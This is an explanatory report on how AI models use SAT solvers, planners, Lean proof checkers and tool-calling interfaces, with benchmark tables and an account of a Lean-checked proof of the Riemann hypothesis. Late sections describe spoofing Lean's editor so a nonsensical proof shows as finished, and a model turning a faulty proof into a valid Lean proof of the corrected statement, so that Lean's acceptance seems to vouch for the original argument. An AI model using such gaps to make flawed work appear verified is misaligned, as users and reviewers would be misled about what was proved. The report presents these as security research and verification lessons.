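The input needs four variables, A, B, C and D. Each is true if that exam is in the morning and false if it is in the afternoon. The conditions are written as clauses, which are lists of alternatives where at least one must be true. The student's clash takes two clauses. "C or D" stops both exams from being in the afternoon, and "not C or not D" stops both from being in the morning. For the rooms, any three exams must include at least one in the afternoon, as in "not A or not B or not C", and at least one in the morning, as in "A or B or C". There are four ways to choose three exams, and each needs both clauses, so the rooms take eight clauses.

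The solver might then work like this:

1. It guesses that A is true. Nothing follows yet.
2. It guesses that B is true. Now "not A or not B or not C" can hold only if C is false, and the matching clause for drama makes D false too.
3. It finds a conflict, because "C or D" has failed.
4. It traces the conflict back to A and B both being true, and adds a new clause, "not A or not B".
5. It takes back its guess about B but keeps A. The new clause makes B false.
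6. It guesses that C is true, which makes D false. Every clause now holds.

Art and chemistry are in the morning, and biology and drama are in the afternoon. The solver learned from its failed guess that art and biology can't both be in the morning. This clause wasn't in its input, and the solver will never try that combination again. With four exams this saves almost no work, but in a timetable with 300 exams, a clause like this rules out a quarter of all 2³⁰⁰ combinations. If the learned clauses lead to a conflict without any guesses, the solver has proved that no timetable exists.

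### A proof of 200 terabytes

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) settled whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. The solver's input has one variable for each number and two clauses for each triple, one ruling out three reds and the other ruling out three blues.

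A suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. The larger set can be coloured in 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways, a number with 2,356 digits, which is far too many to check one by one. The team first removed triples that couldn't affect the answer, which left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. One solver then split the problem into a million cases, and a clause-learning solver helped to solve them. This took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 cores.

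The team's judgement also mattered. They estimated that the job would take 300,000 hours with the standard rule for splitting the problem. Adjusting the rule by hand made the job almost nine times as fast. Brooker thought a more computational method might improve such rules, which are part of a solver.

Anyone can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Showing that none exists for 7,825 is harder, so the solver wrote a proof that a separate program could check step by step. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 processor-hours. Part of the reason no colouring exists is that in every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 share the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't be either colour.

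### Twelve models with and without Python

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use solvers on problems of this kind. Its software generates questions from 39 templates, including timetables for golfers, graph colouring and placing chess queens so that none attack each other. A model must give a solution or state that none exists. A solver has already determined whether a solution exists, and a program checks any solution the model gives.

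Each model attempted the 329 problems in the main set under two conditions. In one, it could only reason in text. In the other, it could also run Python for up to eight rounds, with several solvers installed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, the share of Python calls that used a SAT solver or a closely related solver, and the share that ran ordinary loops instead.

| Model | Text only | With Python | Calls using a solver | Calls using loops |
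|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 41% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 34% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 30% | 60% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | 48% | 39% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% | 47% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | 20% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 59.9% | 44% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | 60% | 36% |
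| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0% | 36.5% | 44% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | 19% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% | 1% | 48% |

The six models that Pati and colleagues class as frontier models (GPT-5.5, Grok, two Claude models and two Gemini models) gained 28 points on average with Python. On an easier set of 266 problems, the same six gained only about 8 points, from 82% to 90%. Python lowered some of the other models' scores on this easier set. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, fell from 82.7% to 71.8%.

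The models that gained most did not stand out for writing proper solver input. Sonnet gained 52 points while mostly running loops, many of them small search programs it had written for a single problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro used solvers more than any other model but gained less than 2 points. Most of its failures with Python (118 of 193) ended without a usable answer, for instance because it ran out of rounds or wrote something the software couldn't read.

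Llama's gain is misleading. About 31% of the problems have no solution, so a program that always answered "impossible" would score about 31%. With Python, Llama was right on 96% of the impossible problems but only 4% of the others.

Sonnet did improve with Python, but comparison with its text-only score exaggerates how much. Pati and colleagues ran Sonnet without the extended reasoning that most of the other leading models used. In text, it was right 72% of the time about whether a solution existed, but it often couldn't produce one. Opus reached the limit of 16,384 tokens per answer on 128 of the 329 problems. A higher limit would probably have narrowed the gap, and so would newer models, since all twelve date from April 2026 or earlier.

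Python also cut the average cost of a problem from 28 to 15 cents for GPT-5.5 and from 43 to 21 cents for Opus, because a short program replaced a long chain of thought. But the models rarely succeeded with a single call. When Pati and colleagues counted only the answers that Sonnet reached within four rounds, its score dropped from 70.5% to 33.7%.

### What fits into a token budget

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* tries to explain, in general, cases like Opus running out of tokens. Its two theorems compare a model that can call a tool with the same model without one.

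One theorem concerns a black box that returns a random string of m bits for each question and always gives the same string for the same question. A model that can call the box gets the string right every time, while a model that has to guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷ for 256 bits. The theorem is correct, but like the argument from fresh data, it doesn't apply to a solver, because a solver's answer follows from the question.

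The other theorem is about computation. Suppose a task involves checking every number up to n. A Python loop that does this takes a few dozen tokens, whether n is a hundred or ten million. A model that writes out each check needs more tokens as n grows. At ten tokens per check, a budget of 64,000 tokens runs out at 6,400 numbers. For any budget that fits the program, there is some n for which the written-out version doesn't fit. A model with the tool can also do anything the text-only model can do within the budget, by not calling the tool.

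The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Both models have the same weights, and the one with the tool can write a correct program.
- The budget counts every token in the prompt, the model's output and the exchange with the tool, but not the tool's own computing time.
- The question and the tool's answer are short. The paper's example of solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns breaks this rule unless the million coefficients are already in a file, because the model would otherwise have to read or write them all.
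- The text-only model has to follow the same algorithm and spell out its steps.

The last assumption matters most because the theorem compares strategies, and a text-only model may use a better one. One of Pati's problems asks for an ordering of the numbers 0 to 10 in which the gaps between neighbours are 1 to 10 in some order. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved it without Python by alternating between the two ends (0, 10, 1, 9, 2, 8 and so on), which requires no search.

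The proof first fixes the budget and then uses a problem too large for it. A larger budget may be enough for a problem of that size, so the theorem doesn't identify any particular timetabling problem that a text-only model can't solve.

The paper also includes an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After training with Python, it solved 82.0% of 512 hard competition problems in at least one of 256 attempts, compared with 68.4% for a text-only version. It still scored about nine points higher on problems that seemed to need insight more than computation. The text-only version appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, without the extra training, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than from Python.

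### Models that suggest plans

A model can also propose a solution and let a program check it, instead of describing the problem to a solver. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his co-authors argued for this in a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The model suggests a plan, and external checkers look for faults, such as unloading a parcel from a truck that isn't carrying it. If they find one, the software reports it to the model, which tries again.

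The system accepts only plans that pass the checks, so an accepted plan is as reliable as the checkers and the task description they use. The system may still never find a plan that passes. Kambhampati also wanted models to help write task descriptions, with people checking the result.

He based his case on how badly models planned alone. In 2023, his group found that GPT-4 produced a correct plan for only about 12% of tasks on average. When a checker reported GPT-4's mistakes back to it for up to 15 rounds, it reached 82% on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and 70% on a delivery task. It reached only about 10% on a version of Blocksworld that had the same logic but misleading names for the actions. This suggested that GPT-4 relied on familiar words, and that a checker can't help much if the model rarely suggests anything close to a valid plan.

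These results are now out of date. By September 2024, the same group had reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, could solve 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones unaided. Those problems had at most five blocks.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder tasks, and have since added models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks. The models couldn't use tools. They were compared with three conventional planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and each planner had 30 minutes per task. In a second test, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

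| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best single planner and did almost as well when the names were removed. Its reasoning shows that it still identified four of the eight domains from their structure, so training on similar tasks may have helped, but its performance also dropped only slightly on the other four. Some of the models' plans ran to hundreds of steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729, whereas Guo's models began to fail at twenty or thirty swaps.

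This is the strongest evidence so far that a general model can take over a solver's function, but it doesn't yet show that the planners are redundant. The systems were good at different tasks. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253, more than Gemini did, and adding Gemini would have raised the total to at least 282.

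The planners also needed far less computing power. They ran on one processor core and typically solved a task in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory to run. The test accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues think conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. A separate program checked every plan, so the checker is the part of Kambhampati's proposal that has held up best.

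The tasks were already written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, which lists the conditions and effects of each action. When a model has to write the PDDL itself and pass it to a planner, results vary by model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 reached 100% on three of four kinds of task this way, well above its scores alone. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 77% to 92%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% with or without the planner.

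*PDDLCoder* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash did better when planning directly in text than when writing PDDL for a planner by any tested method except the paper's own, though the order changed with other models. A planner can't correct a bad description of the problem, so a model that plans well but formalises badly may do better without a planner.

### When the solver answers the wrong question

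Suppose a model writes the clauses for the four exams and includes the one that stops chemistry and drama from both being in the morning, but not "C or D", which stops them from both being in the afternoon. The solver guesses that art and biology are in the morning and concludes that chemistry and drama are in the afternoon. This timetable satisfies every clause the model wrote, so the solver is correct to return it, even though one student would have to sit two exams at once.

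The school can catch this error by comparing the timetable with its list of students. A constraint that is too strict is harder to notice. If the model misreads the question and allows only one exam per session, the solver will correctly report that four exams don't fit into two sessions, and it can even supply a valid proof. The school then has no timetable to inspect, and the proof shows only that the clauses contradict each other, not that they describe the school correctly.

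The same condition applies to the Pythagorean triples proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of that proof, by a checker that had itself been formally proved correct. The check confirmed the theorem "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". This condition is easy to accept because the program that writes the clauses has 19 lines and a person can read them, but a user who asks a model for a timetable may never see the clauses.

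Benchmarks can have this problem too. Pati's harder set includes 22 questions about colouring a graph so that no two connected points match, and 18 of them have a solution. With Python, all six leading models correctly judged which ones could be solved, but the checking program accepted only one to three of each model's 18 colourings. A few lines of Python can check a colouring, so the models probably didn't get nearly all of them wrong. GPT-5.5 also scored lower on these questions with Python (32%) than without it (41%).

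The checking program inserts a colouring into the benchmark's own solver input and runs the solver again. If that input contains a condition that the question doesn't mention, the program will reject correct answers. It did reject a correct answer on the easier set, where DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the right two numbers in a format the program didn't accept. If hidden conditions also explain the graph results, Python helped the models more than their scores suggest.

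## Mathematical proof: models that find, programs that check

Since 2024, general models have taken over much of the work of finding mathematical proofs. Separate programs still check proofs written in a formal language. In November 2026, these programs confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody, including the mathematician who released it, could explain from beginning to end.

### From geometry engines to plain English

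The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In January 2024, DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine is a program that applies hand-written rules of geometry until it can deduce nothing new.

DeepMind illustrated the method with a proof that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. When the engine runs out of deductions, the language model suggests an extra point, such as D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so the engine can deduce that their angles match. On 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the model's suggestions. DeepMind had trained the model only on machine-made geometry proofs, so it was no more general than the engine.

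That July, an improved AlphaGeometry and a new system, AlphaProof, solved four of the year's six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. It learned much as AlphaZero had learned chess, by attempting millions of formal problems and training on the proofs that Lean accepted. People first had to translate the contest problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours in total.

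In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. They used no geometry engine, no human translation into Lean and no search for formal proofs. This fits Sutton's pattern well, since hand-written geometry rules went from essential to unnecessary in eighteen months.

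Using Lean was still no handicap, since the startup Harmonic also solved five of the 2025 problems with a system whose proofs Lean checked. People had to mark the English proofs, which they can do when proofs are a few pages long. Olympiad officials marked Gemini's, and three former medallists marked those by OpenAI's model.

### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof on the second line:

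```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The second line builds the proof. The right half of h proves q, the left half proves p, and the brackets join them in that order. Lean's kernel works out what each piece proves and compares the result with the statement. If someone puts the left half first, the pair proves "p and q" instead, and Lean rejects it.

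People rarely write long proofs in this much detail. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps. For example, Lean's website has a proof that factorials are always positive. One line splits the problem into the cases 0 and n + 1, and a tactic called grind proves both. The kernel checks the steps a tactic produces, just as it checks those a language model writes.

Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one because the finder has to choose each step. If ten steps look plausible at every point, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of 30 steps, but the kernel only has to check the 30 steps it is given. The fastest check of the Riemann proof took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about 3.5 thread-hours. The numerical check of the first 12 trillion zeros had taken 7.5 million core-hours.

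The gap between the computing needed to find a proof and to check it shrinks when the proof is little more than a record of a search. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples took almost half as much computing to check as to find.

### A proof without a paper

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 and said he had found it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and a Lean archive. The archive has 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he didn't publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

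The proof covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are similar to the zeta function and describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first proves that certain sums over prime numbers do not exceed a limit throughout ranges that start as far out as one likes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push such a sum over the limit, so no such zero exists. The third concludes that there are none on the left either, because the zeros in question come in pairs mirrored across the line.

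All the difficulty is in the first stage. According to Maier, Alpöge started from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method uses polynomials with many repeated zeros, but a repeated zero has no obvious equivalent in the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate a repeated zero with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns highly symmetric functions of one kind into functions of another.

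Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The effort had begun to show results before its final phase, which ran from 6 October to 16 November according to Alpöge's note. In early September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the hypothesis.

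Konstantin Kakaes, who writes Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, thinks this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge gives the model more credit, writing in his note that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Both could be right if Alpöge's guidance mattered most in choosing a direction and least in the later stages.

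Experts could make little sense of the four-page note. One told Kakaes that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to judge a theorem that comes with Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
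2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can be wrong. His deliberately flawed version covers all natural numbers a, b and c, and exponents of 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because a false statement is valid Lean code. The kernel would reject any attempt to prove it, but would accept a correct proof of a statement that a mistake had made too easy.

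Stating a theorem formally can take thousands of lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully.

The Riemann hypothesis is a much easier case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already added a formal statement of it to Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, as described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had examined it there long before there was a proof. Under this statement, every number at which the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, except the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and 1.

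The exception for 1 shows how a definition can go wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, and Mathlib's zeta function equals about −0.977 there. Since that value isn't 0, the exception makes no difference. If the construction had produced 0, however, 1 would have counted as a zero off the line and the statement would have been false. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that the first formal version left out the exception until Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem.

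Anyone who wants to trust the proof therefore has to read about twenty lines, including the statements about L-functions, which came with the release rather than from Mathlib. That is little enough for people to check well. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement.

Compiling the code took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

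Code that compiles can still prove the wrong theorem. For instance, a file could replace the zeta function with a function that is always 1. That function has no zeros, so "all its zeros lie on the line" would be trivially true. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate challenge file that contained only the statements and imported only Mathlib. Two programs then compared the challenge file with what Alpöge's code proved, including the definitions that the statements use.

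### Sutherland's figures

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his results within hours in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). He ran the checks with Claude Code's help. Three of the programs in the table, nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean, are separate from Lean's kernel.

| Program | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler | All 175,187 files | No errors |
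| Lean's own kernel | Every file separately | Accepted all |
| nanoda | The full exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The full exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche, comparison mode | Five theorems against the challenge file | All five matched |
| lean4lean | Every compiled file | Accepted all, five of them after Sutherland raised a step limit |

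The exported proof is a 61.6-gigabyte file that lists every definition and proof step. It contains only data, so code hidden in the Lean files can't interfere with the checkers that read it. Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes what it needs.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through Buzzard's questions one by one and certified both the statement and the proof. Maier notes that the next morning, two single-threaded versions of Lean's kernel were still working through the exported file, and the official comparison program had not completed its kernel checks. However, Lean's kernel had already accepted each file of the archive separately.

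That delay soon stopped mattering, because on 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic released a second Lean proof of the same five theorems. It is a rewrite, also made with Claude, and its compact edition is about 76,000 lines long. According to Jay, it builds in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. A day later, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that six kernels had accepted it, including two versions of Lean's own.

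Volunteers had tried to delete every part of the original that the final theorems didn't use, but this removed at most 8% of it and left code that didn't compile. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original. Most of the rest is supporting tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Sernau's team could rewrite all of this freely because the challenge file stayed the same and the kernels could check the new version from scratch.

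People are still a long way from understanding the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright.

### Results from a single prompt

On 6 October, six weeks before Alpöge's release, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results at once. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, reports 377 results and says most came from a single prompt. Buzzard counts 722 papers. So months of expert guidance may be necessary for the hardest problems, but clearly not for research mathematics in general.

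About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the code didn't always verify the main claim. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard found around 38 where the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Buzzard stresses OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and suspects it published the papers before some of the formal proofs were ready.

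OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is fairly weak evidence that Lean helps avoid such errors, because more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

Even a complete Lean proof of the right theorem may not vouch for the paper beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the polynomial

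p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises p as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and a user who saw only that result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

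The same thing happened, less visibly, with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026) and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean proof needs five, so the Lean result is weaker at that point. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

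Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. Their objection matters to readers who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, since no program has checked the lemma as the paper states it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. That result covers arbitrarily ambiguous texts, so it is little guide to how often a good model will mistranslate a carefully written paper.

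Torres points out that Alpöge's release avoids the mismatch because there is no written proof to compare it with. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that you can start with any number, halve it if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1, and eventually reach 1 by repeating this. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

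Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). For one complicated kind of definition, Lean's kernel failed to check part of the input. nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug in an older version made it wrongly accept what Lean had skipped. The nanoda bug was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of the report.

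Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, takes a harsher view of the episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that Lean puts too much into its kernel. He compares a second checker to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, but that doesn't start when the first one breaks down. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the second checker did make errors harder to get through, because fooling both programs took two separate bugs. De Moura's argument is stronger for the Riemann proof, because a hidden flaw would have had to get past several checkers with different designs, after people and models had spent months searching those checkers for bugs.

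Other parts of Lean can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a bug in Lean's function for extracting pieces of text. The firm used the bug to make Lean's editor show the blue ticks of a finished proof beside a nonsensical one, although the kernel was not at fault. The Lean Language Reference treats these ticks as the lightest of several checks, suitable for honest work. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and recommends comparing them with a separate challenge file.

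Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, decided that the answer was a checker that had itself been proved correct. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he recalls that his first attempt, in July, was too slow because it justified every step in the language of set theory. Claude wrote the second, con-leche, and proved it correct under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, there is a model of them in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one unless set theory is inconsistent.

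de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that this rules out programming mistakes in the checker without slowing it down. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel. A fault could still come from the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had an AI translate it into Rust, a different programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

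This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. But a kernel bug would matter only if that proof depended on it. Breitner also says he has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### Proofs about software

con-leche is an example of formal verification, in which someone proves that a program behaves as its specification requires. This used to be too expensive for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

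In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs in the library first, since a false property has no proof. Anthropic's account, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, describes a proof for a RISC-V library, which shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing every input would establish the same thing if there were few enough of them, but a proof can cover them all at once.

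These proofs are narrower than the one for seL4, so the comparison with 20 person-years overstates the model's achievement. A library without memory errors may still return wrong answers. Choosing which property to prove is also harder than checking a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because people rarely have an agreed definition of what software should do.

### The work that is left for the checker

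In mathematics, models have replaced AlphaGeometry's hand-written rules and the human translators of 2024. They now also write proofs, shorten them and build new checkers. But a checker built by a model is still a tool, and Sutherland had to run it as a separate program.

A model could in principle check proofs by reading them, but this is unattractive at the scale of the 1,468,418 declarations that con-leche accepted. A model that misjudged one declaration in a million, on average, would have only about a 23% chance of checking them all without a mistake, if its mistakes were independent. It would also need far more than three minutes of ordinary computing.

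Models are already useful for checking proofs that no kernel can read. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading the draft for months. Once a model has located an error, a mathematician can confirm it. If the models had found nothing, that would not have been enough to certify the proof, which would still have needed either many more months of expert reading or a version in Lean.

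## How agents reach their tools: fixed menus, code and self-made tools

Developers have usually let models call solvers and proof checkers through a fixed menu of tools, with the model filling in a structured form for each call. Some now let the model write a program that makes the calls, and a few train models to write the tools as well. This choice matters most for agents, models that work through a long task by calling tools repeatedly.

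### Forms and programs

Suppose a user wants the circumference of a circle whose radius is 7, along with the area of a square whose sides are 5 long, and there is a tool for each. With forms, the model writes two requests:

```
{"tool": "circumference", "radius": 7}
{"tool": "square_area", "side": 5}
```

With code, the model sees the same tools as Python functions and writes one program:

```
from tools import circumference, square_area
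print(circumference(radius=7))
print(square_area(side=5))
```

The two methods work about equally well here, but they differ more when one step uses the result of another. If the user wants a square whose sides are as long as the circle's circumference, a model using forms has to request the circumference, wait for the answer, 43.98, and copy it into a second form. A program can store the number in a variable and use it in the next step, so the model doesn't have to copy it.

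Programs can also repeat a call. To find the three most populous of 50 countries, a model using forms writes 50 requests, reads 50 answers and ranks them itself. A program can do the same with a loop and a sort. Forms leave the model with exact bookkeeping, which models do less reliably than code. But one syntax error can stop a whole program, including the calls that were correct, and the developer needs a safe place to run code that nobody has reviewed.

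### Fourteen models on 309 tasks

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), Patel, Sen and colleagues at the consultancy PwC compared the two interfaces on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard benchmark for tool calls. They tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026, and counted a task as solved only if the model made every required call with the right inputs.

| Model | Forms | Code | Difference (points) |
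|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | +10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% | +6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% | +4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% | +4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% | +1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% | +1.3 |
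| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | −19.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | −26.9 |

Code matched or beat forms for 11 of the 14 models. Each score has a margin of error of roughly four or five points, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra gained the most, but from a low base. With forms, they scored below GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and with code they only just passed GPT-4o's score with forms.

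The three models that did much worse with code all made the same mistake in scripts of more than one line. They wrote the characters \n, which stand for a line break, instead of starting a new line, so Python rejected the script. Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, made this mistake and the older GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, didn't. A few lines of ordinary code, which would themselves be a scaffold, might have rescued many of these scripts by repairing the line breaks.

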